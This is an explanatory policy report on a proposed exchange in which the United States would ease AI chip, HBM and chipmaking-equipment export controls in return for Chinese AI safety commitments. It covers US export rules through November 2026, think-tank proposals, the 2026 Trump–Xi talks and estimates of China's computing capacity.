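# Easing chip and equipment export controls in exchange for AI safety commitments from China

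## What would the United States and China exchange?

Chips for safety is a proposed exchange in which the United States would ease its export controls on AI hardware, which restrict China's supply of computing power. In return, China would make AI safety or nonproliferation commitments that American officials could check, limiting how it builds, tests or shares AI systems.

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed good, software or service abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these controls. They cover AI chips, the memory those chips need, the machines that make both and, since November 2026, the rental of chips abroad. Easing them in exchange for AI safety commitments from China is a proposal, not US policy. Before a summit in Shenzhen that month, US officials said that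 export controls were not up for negotiation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

### The hardware

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Both jobs consist largely of multiplying enormous tables of numbers, and the chip does many of these multiplications at once. It can only work as fast as it receives the numbers, which are delivered by high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of layers of ordinary working memory (DRAM), stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that when processors get faster, memory must gain capacity and speed too, or part of the processor's power is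 wasted. Almost every AI chip for a large data centre therefore contains HBM.

Chipmaking equipment is used a step earlier, to make the chips themselves. A lithography tool prints a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, and other machines add and remove material to turn the pattern into transistors and wiring. Factories need these machines to make both processors and memory. A country that can make good processors but not good memory still has to import the memory. China was in roughly that position in 2024, when BIS wrote that Chinese AI chips relied on HBM from abroad.

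A Chinese company that wants computing power can buy finished chips, use chips that Chinese factories make with foreign machines and memory, or rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre. American controls now apply to all three.

### How a control works

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which has a numbered entry for each kind of controlled good. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which describes them by performance, regardless of brand. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

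HBM falls under the same entry if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. BIS set the limit per unit of area so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more but smaller stacks. Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit.

BIS decides which chipmaking machines to control largely by whether they can make "advanced-node" chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) lists the criteria: processors and other logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or less, or with transistors that are not flat; storage memory with 128 layers or more; and DRAM beyond certain limits on cell size or density. The DRAM limits date from December 2024. They replaced a test based on the width of circuit features, which factories could pass while packing in far more memory, either by using more compact cells or by stacking. Such thresholds need periodic updates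 because engineers design around them.

Many of the goods are made outside the United States. BIS claims authority over some of them through "foreign direct product" rules, which cover foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. BIS presumes that any integrated circuit has passed through at least one such tool, so a foreign machine that contains a chip can fall under US rules when certain Chinese factories on the Entity List order it. The list names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. BIS generally exempts shipments from a group of partner countries whose governments can control the equipment themselves.

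To ship a controlled item, an exporter applies for a licence from BIS, which decides together with other agencies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review has no default answer, and officials judge each sale individually. BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). It expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

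### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed the first broad controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also restricted the help Americans could give to advanced chip production there. BIS cited concerns about military modernisation, weapons design and testing, and mass surveillance.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security revised both the chip and equipment controls in October 2023. It added more kinds of equipment, adjusted the performance limits for chips, and extended the licence requirement to more countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them to China. It also extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' orders for sites outside China.

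Before the rule of December 2, 2024, a Chinese manufacturer could import HBM as a separate part and mount it beside a processor made in China. In that rule, BIS added HBM to the control list expressly to slow this kind of domestic production, and also extended the equipment controls.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of export licenses for chips at or below the level of Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will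 not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

### The rule of November 2026

Of the ways Chinese companies could use advanced AI chips, renting them remotely stayed open longest. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips, or any software or technology. BIS had once advised that the export rules did not apply to a company selling computing capacity, because it ships nothing to its customer. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose to be among the top importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much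 of that rise to data centres that sold computing time to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places, and access through a middleman. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI", after an executive order changed the government's term.

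"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is 16,000 TPP per chip. Leading laboratories train their models on far more chips, typically tens of thousands. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources and workloads over a network. Data centres without such links appear to be counted separately.

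The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia opens with local customers and a year later sells more than the permitted capacity to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a licence for chips it already has. Centres that had such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters must ask data centres who owns and controls their customers. If a centre will not give enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

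BIS reviews the applications case by case rather than imposing a ban, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show a user. The data-centre control does not cover HBM as a separate part, because the December 2024 rule already does. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to roughly 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that group. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter meets reporting duties.

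BIS maintains that renting to Chinese companies on this scale was illegal all along, because the 2023 rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese entity. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice on cloud services. A concession allowing such rentals would therefore loosen a three-year-old restriction if BIS is right, but restore what was lawful in October 2026 if it is wrong.

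### The position in December 2026

| What a Chinese company seeks | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| AI chips up to the H200's level, shipped from the United States to China | Exporter needs a licence; case-by-case review if it meets the January 2026 conditions |
| More powerful AI chips | Exporter needs a licence; presumption of denial |
| AI chips for the company's own site outside China | Exporter needs a licence; presumption of denial |
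| HBM as a separate part | Exporter needs a licence |
| Equipment for making advanced-node chips | Exporter needs a licence; wider limits for factories on the Entity List |
| Rented computing power abroad above 12 million TPP | Chip supplier or data centre needs a licence; case-by-case review; recommender systems exempt |

The HBM and equipment controls appear not to have changed much since December 2024. Because the chip rules are layered, a Chinese company that orders H200s for its own building in Malaysia faces, on paper, a presumption of denial, while a Malaysian company that orders the same chips to rent to that Chinese company gets a case-by-case review.

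### Four ways of easing

Easing the controls could mean any of four steps. One is for BIS to raise a threshold in the control list, such as the TPP above which an AI chip needs a licence. Chips below the new threshold would no longer fall under that control. Exporters would not have to apply for licences under it, so BIS would have no opportunity to set conditions for particular buyers.

BIS could also keep the control threshold where it is and grant licences. Exporters would still have to apply and name the buyer, and BIS could refuse individual shipments or attach conditions to them. The January 2026 rule is this kind of easing, even though it contains performance limits. Those limits determine which chips qualify for case-by-case review, and controlled chips below them still need a licence.

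The United States could allow Chinese companies remote access to machines in other countries, which would keep the hardware out of China. To do this, BIS could approve applications from data centres abroad or lift the limit of 12 million TPP.

A US promise not to tighten controls further would give China no additional hardware, only some assurance about rules that Washington has considered or drafted but does not apply. One example is the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. BIS has not repealed the rule and can reinstate it without further notice, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points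 out in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

### What Beijing would promise

A safety commitment is a promise about how a state's own AI systems are developed, tested, released or used. China might promise, for example, that its developers will run agreed tests on their most capable models before release. The Los Angeles Times reported that standards for testing advanced models and a direct channel for AI emergencies were on the agenda when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prepared to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen.

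A nonproliferation commitment is a promise to keep dangerous AI capabilities from other states, criminals or terrorists. The standard example concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the "weights"). Anyone can then copy and run the model, and nobody can recall it. China might promise that no Chinese company will publish the weights of a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon. The United States formally had its own control on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

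A state could keep either promise and neglect the other. For example, a laboratory can test a model thoroughly and then publish its weights, or it can guard a model's weights closely but use the model in a power grid without testing it.

Neither promise would address the main reason that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given for the controls. In 2024 its chief concern was China's military modernisation, and a Chinese army would worry American officials no less if its AI models were well tested. BIS also mentioned the danger that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, which a nonproliferation commitment might reduce. Washington would therefore be compromising on China's military modernisation to make progress on AI safety.

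This sets the proposal apart from deals Washington has already made over the same controls. According to Crowell & Moring, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, in exchange for a pause in China's restrictions on rare earth exports. The Trump administration has also sought a share of Nvidia's revenue from selling the H20 and H200 in China. Neither the minerals nor the money changes how China develops AI, though both can be valuable. Even the detailed conditions of January 2026 bind only the exporter and the buyer. They protect American customers' priority in chip orders and require screening of who uses the chips, but they do not require the Chinese government to commit to anything about how its laboratories test models or whether they publish them.

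## Who has proposed the exchange, who rejects it, and what have the governments discussed?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in the Washington Post in January 2023 that he backed the new chip controls because it seemed plausible that they would give the United States a big lead in AI. Three years later he argued in the New York Times that the controls had failed, and that Washington should seek an AI safety agreement with Beijing much as it had once sought nuclear agreements with Moscow. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, a news magazine, he said he would consider "the sweetener of removing or loosening the chip controls" if the United States needed to add it to get an agreement.

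### Two proposals to ease the controls

Mallaby worries most that criminals and terrorists will obtain powerful AI. Chinese laboratories, which he put about six months behind American ones, publish the weights of many of their models. He fears that a Chinese company will publish the weights of a model equivalent to Mythos, which its American developer, Anthropic, says can outperform people at some hacking tasks. He therefore wants both governments to review models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful ones. He expects other countries to accept these rules because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

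He would rely on deterrence to manage the rivalry between the two governments, as in the Cold War, and limit the agreement to dangers that both face from third parties. He would not give up the export controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain in force. But he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and doubts that they help dialogue.

Mallaby bases his belief that China might agree largely on about 30 conversations about AI during an eight-day book tour. People brought up safety without his asking, which contradicted what friends from the Biden administration had told him to expect. Mallaby admits this is thin evidence. His Chinese translator warned him that the discussion was confined to an elite and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

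One Chinese chief executive told Mallaby he was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open-weight. The Wire China's interviewer asked whether a deal was needed if China was going to restrict its models for its own reasons. Mallaby answered that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home but still tolerate the export of an open-weight version, since the damage would fall on Western networks. (Beijing would then have difficulty keeping people in China from downloading the same weights.) On this view, American concessions would secure only measures that China would not take on its own.

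Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, has objected that a treaty would struggle to define what it forbids. Inspectors can tell a nuclear weapon from a civilian reactor, but the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work. A ban on publishing model weights avoids part of this problem because publication is visible, but the two governments would still have to agree on which models the ban covers.

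Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, designed a multilateral version two years earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts members' exports of nuclear material, and of equipment for processing it, to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for training and releasing frontier models and check whether states comply. Only states that comply could import the chips.

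He would build the agreement in four phases:

1. The exporting countries give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its possession, and auditors inspect a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, for example a means of confirming where a chip is.
4. The exporting countries withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

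The first three phases mostly make the existing export controls easier to enforce, and governments could adopt them without deciding on the fourth. Belfield also expects access to chips to remain an incentive after the first delivery. Chips go out of date within a few years at most, so a country cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. A government that stopped complying would lose access to the next generation.

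China could qualify under these rules, but Belfield does not expect it to join the agency at first. He cites hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. He thinks the agency would more likely begin with US allies. Under his proposal, China could be freed from the controls whenever it accepts the safeguards and passes the checks. The agreement would tighten restrictions on some other countries. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips and, when he wrote, had no effective regulation of frontier AI.

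Mallaby and Belfield disagree about how well the controls work. Mallaby is open to giving them up because he thinks they achieve little. If so, there would be little to withhold under the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield wants to use the controls as an incentive because he thinks they work, and he judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making such chips itself. If he is right, the United States would give up much more by offering the sweetener than Mallaby allows. Belfield also says his case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less computing power.

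### Agreements without relief

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urge President Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China but do not propose easing export controls. They agree with Mallaby that the controls have slowed China but cannot stop it from eventually building very powerful AI. They conclude that Washington should cooperate with China on catastrophic risks while continuing to compete.

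Brundage and Werner would offer China reassurance instead of chips. They want American leaders to make clear that the United States does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. If Chinese leaders believed that an American lead threatened their survival, they might neglect safety or even go to war, whereas less frightened leaders would find it easier to take precautions. Each country would make commitments that the other could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. China would have to trust American intentions while the United States restricts its access to technology, and Brundage and Werner do not explain how the reassurance would remain credible under those restrictions.

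Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, wrote just before the Beijing summit in May that any chips-for-safety deal "ought to be rejected" (Singer 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). He also considers a broad bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

Singer mostly argues that Washington no longer needs the trade to have a useful conversation with China, and says little directly against the trade itself. China has begun to invest more in AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Since both countries now take these risks seriously, Singer thinks they can discuss the risks out of self-interest.

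His agenda is deliberately narrow. Officials and company experts would compare ways of testing models, including how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They would not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or any specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. Such talks would require few concessions from either Washington or Beijing. Even if the two sides shared excellent testing methods, Chinese companies could remain free to publish the weights of a dangerous model, which is what Mallaby wants to prevent.

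### Talks with tighter controls

Sebastian Mallaby and Chris McGuire, colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, debated the exchange in the think tank's 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. McGuire had worked on the chip controls in Biden's National Security Council. Mallaby suggested that the Biden administration could have recruited China to help keep AI from terrorists and rogue states if it had not chosen to deprive China of chips.

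McGuire replied that officials had considered this and rejected it. They thought managing AI jointly with China would be much riskier than having a large American advantage, which they believed they could secure. They also doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith. According to McGuire, Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States used against the Soviet Union to win the Cold War.

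McGuire nevertheless wants to talk to China, citing a Cold War precedent. The United States developed locks that prevented anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, and it cooperated quietly with Moscow on them because neither government wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use a weapon. McGuire thinks AI could allow similar cooperation. No government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to produce, so he sees no need to give China advanced technology in return for helping to prevent this. He adds that if the chips helped China overtake the United States, Washington would have little reason to trust Beijing to keep its safety commitments.

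McGuire's argument works best for dangers that threaten both countries equally, and less well for hacking tools that, in Mallaby's example, China might keep from its own citizens but let others use against the West. To deal with open-weight models, McGuire would first constrain China's AI capabilities, because the best ones come from China. He concedes that this would not fully solve the problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, and he does not think the United States has a good answer to that.

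In May 2026 McGuire told Politico that talks should accompany controls that expand the American lead "as much as possible", according to the news site Domino Theory. Washington could then choose the AI rules it thinks best and press China to adopt them.

Anthropic also called for tighter controls in a policy memo that month. According to Domino Theory's summary, the company argued that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe. The company said both governments might also hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from a larger American lead. Its argument is incomplete, because American companies also race one another, and a national lead does not relieve that pressure. A Chinese laboratory that falls further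 behind may also have more reason to hurry.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, criticized the memo, objecting that Anthropic had not explained how deeper engagement on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". If Washington publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying, he wrote, that "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Triolo is arguing against combining talks with tighter controls, and someone could agree with him and still refuse to loosen the present ones.

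### The disputed American lead

Mallaby estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind American ones and considers that a short lag. Delays in adopting a model can last longer, for example while a law firm's clients decide whether to let AI handle their files. If China adopts models faster, a slightly better American model may bring little practical advantage.

McGuire accepts that deployment matters when the gap is small, but he says that no difference in deployment could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He expects the controls to widen the gap because each new generation of models needs more computing power. By his estimate, Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on the most generous assumptions about its factories. He says Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's, and he calculates from Huawei's own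 plans that it will be 17 times better in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, provided the United States does not supply it.

These claims are compatible because Mallaby is comparing finished models and McGuire is comparing chip supplies. Chinese developers can stay close with fewer chips partly through distillation, which means training their own models on a rival model's answers to a great many queries. Both men accept that distillation helps the follower, but McGuire expects it to become harder if American companies restrict access to their best models. The chip shortage would then matter more. Mallaby's case for a trade therefore depends on the gap between models staying small even as the chip shortage grows, while McGuire's argument depends on the shortage eventually widening that gap.

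The others rely less on the American lead. Brundage and Werner wrote in 2025 that Chinese systems trailed the best American ones by some months and that the gap had narrowed. Singer expects Chinese models to reach comparable capabilities soon, which he treats as a reason to begin talks quickly. By contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the American side, thinks the talks are possible because of the lead. Domino Theory quotes him as telling CNBC in May that he did not think Washington would be having the same discussions "if they were this far ahead of us".

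### The official talks

No public account of the official talks reports that either government has formally proposed easing export controls in exchange for AI safety commitments. Chinese officials have sought relief from the controls, and American officials have kept them out of the AI dialogue.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer writes that the Biden administration sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting produced no meaningful progress. Singer also writes that the idea of trading chips for safety was rejected that year, but he does not say who had raised it or how formally. His account comes from the American side of the debate, and Chinese participants might describe their purpose differently.

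Trump and Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda of their Beijing summit in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC there that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and draw up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". This nonproliferation aim is close to Mallaby's. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue the following week but described its purpose much more loosely. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of AI's contribution to human progress and the welfare of the international community.

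Bessent made a more specific proposal when he met Chinese officials in New York on September 20. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he suggested a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and the proposal did not include chip export controls. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua described the exchanges as candid and constructive and said they were part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

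Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system at the White House later that month. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Beijing and Washington summits also produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to January 10, 2027.

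On November 10, Bessent said he planned for the next round, in Shenzhen, to include discussions of model testing, the emergency channel, and keeping humans in command of the technology. This agenda resembles Singer's more than Mallaby's, because nothing on it obliges China to withhold a model. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

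The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department tightened the controls while he prepared the safety talks. This combination was close to what McGuire had recommended and Triolo had warned against. The summit still went ahead, which suggests that Beijing will not necessarily abandon talks over a new restriction. This is weaker evidence against Triolo's warning, which concerned technical cooperation. No public account of the summit describes progress on that.

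After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported a broader remark by Xi, who told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account describes a way to check that the promise is kept. This safety commitment concerns how armies use AI and does not cover what laboratories test or publish.

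Trump gave mixed signals about going further. He said that both he and Xi wanted regulation, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in his speech at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and said the United States would not allow it. A verifiable agreement with China would require Washington to accept some common rules, though it would not have to be global.

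Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's official summary of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Before the summit, American officials had ruled out negotiating over the controls. Bessent kept to that position on November 20, telling CNBC that he expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports, which left the H200 as the most powerful chip the company could sell to China. He argued that the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories to keep their "substantial lead", partly through access to the best chips (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)).

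CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that governments traditionally changed export controls in response to changes in an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat, rather than to win concessions in negotiations. But the Trump administration had already bargained over the Affiliates Rule in the trade truce. Its refusal to bargain in the AI dialogue therefore applies to particular controls and could later be reversed.

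Trump has raised the possibility of selling China better chips, without linking it to safety. In a Fox News interview during the week of the Shenzhen summit, he suggested that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years if they were no longer the most advanced by then. If Washington allows those sales anyway, it will have less to offer in exchange for a safety commitment.

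Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected decisions on the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be left to that meeting.

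## How much would loosening each control give China, and could it be undone?

The value of each concession depends on how much hardware China can already make. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, David Feith put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million "B300-equivalent" chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000. Feith, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls, took both figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that first published them as forecasts in October 2025 in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*

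The B300 was Nvidia's most powerful chip at the time. IFP counts other chips in B300 equivalents by comparing their total processing performance (TPP). A B300 has a TPP of about 60,000 and the older H100 about 15,800, so roughly four H100s count as one B300.

To reach the American figure, IFP estimated how much Nvidia computing power the world had installed by the end of 2025 and assumed that this stock would grow 2.3 times in 2026, which implies 4.34 million new B300-equivalents. It then used Nvidia's 63 percent share of the factory capacity for packaging AI chips to scale the number up to include Google, Amazon and other American designers. For Huawei, IFP collected other analysts' forecasts. The low one came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output by more than half from 2025. The high one came from Bloomberg, which expected output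 to increase.

A newer estimate is higher. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, equal to 880,000 H100s. That is about 232,000 B300-equivalents on IFP's scale, but still less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expected from Nvidia alone. Half of the Huawei chips use slower memory instead of HBM, a difference that processing speed does not reflect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also cautions against relying on operations per second alone. Epoch AI thinks the practical gap is wider than the figures suggest, because Nvidia's software gets more out of each chip.

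### Finished chips

China's chip shortage is one of both quality and quantity. Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Suppose Washington let China import one million H200s. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, and without it the speed is half as much. The B300 launched with a speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers without the shortcut, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025). The conversion is then:

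- **H200:** 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP
- **B300:** 15,000 × 4 bits = 60,000 TPP
- **One million H200s:** 1,000,000 × 15,832 ÷ 60,000 = about 264,000 B300-equivalents

The shipment would be 1.7 to 4.3 times Huawei's 2026 output based on the figures in Feith's testimony, but only about 14 percent larger based on Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia has since listed the B300 at a slightly lower speed, 13,500 trillion operations per second. Using that speed would raise the result to about 293,000.

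Both results probably undervalue the H200, because much of the B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found no evidence that any developer had used such low-precision features at scale. A lab using 8-bit arithmetic would need fewer than four H200s to match a B300.

IFP expects imported chips to add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's, because Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand. Market evidence supports this. Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of one version of the Ascend 950 in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that this would fall short of demand and that the chip's price had risen by about 20 percent.

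The Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips partly hoping that Chinese companies would buy fewer Huawei chips. Lower demand for Huawei chips could matter later, even if it matters little during a shortage. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which Chinese laboratories run their models on Huawei chips, find faults in the software and help Huawei fix them. If Nvidia chips were plentiful, the laboratories would have less reason to do this.

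The exports could also leave American customers with fewer chips. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM, and Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight of the same kind. IFP calculated in 2026 that if memory makers could not increase their output, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Together, the delayed B200s would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the exported H200s. This is the worst case, since memory makers are expanding production.

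Selling Blackwell chips would be a much larger concession. IFP modelled sales of the B30A, a chip with half the B300's reported performance at about half the price. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If China bought 26 percent of Nvidia's planned production, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, the American advantage would shrink to between 3.3 and 4 times. In a scenario IFP calls extreme, where China provides 45 percent of the whole American chip industry's revenue, China would end slightly ahead. IFP opposes these sales, and its scenarios assume that Beijing would let companies buy as much as they wanted.

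Chinese companies could use finished chips as soon as they installed them. If the US government later reversed its decision, it could stop further shipments, but the delivered chips would keep working for years. Their computing power would shrink quickly relative to new sales, because the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same million H200s would equal a share of new sales 40 percent as large after one year.

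H200s would keep their value longer inside China. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation, so its next one, the Ascend 960, should roughly match the H200's arithmetic performance. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has moved up the launch of the first version to early 2027. Even if it arrives on time, Huawei will need memory to make it in quantity. Washington could limit its risk by releasing the H200s in batches, each only after China had met a condition.

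### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing it in volume in late November 2026. Downing also says, without naming a source, that Huawei was shipping its own HBM.

Huawei has relied heavily on old stocks of high-bandwidth memory. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), American officials signalled for nine months that a control was coming, and in that time Huawei and the internet company Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung. Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the date it took effect. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026.

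The number of AI chips that a supply of HBM allows is roughly the number of stacks divided by the number each chip uses, multiplied by the share of chips that survive packaging. Huawei's older Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. If packaging never failed, 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure AI Frontiers gives. With the 80 percent success rate that Epoch AI assumes, one million stacks would be enough for 100,000 910Cs, or about 20,000 B300-equivalents.

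The smaller version of the newer Ascend 950DT needs only four stacks, but they must be more modern than most of those in the stockpile. One million modern stacks would be enough for 200,000 chips, or about 26,000 B300-equivalents. China would therefore need about ten million modern stacks to match the computing power of one million H200s, which contain only six million stacks.

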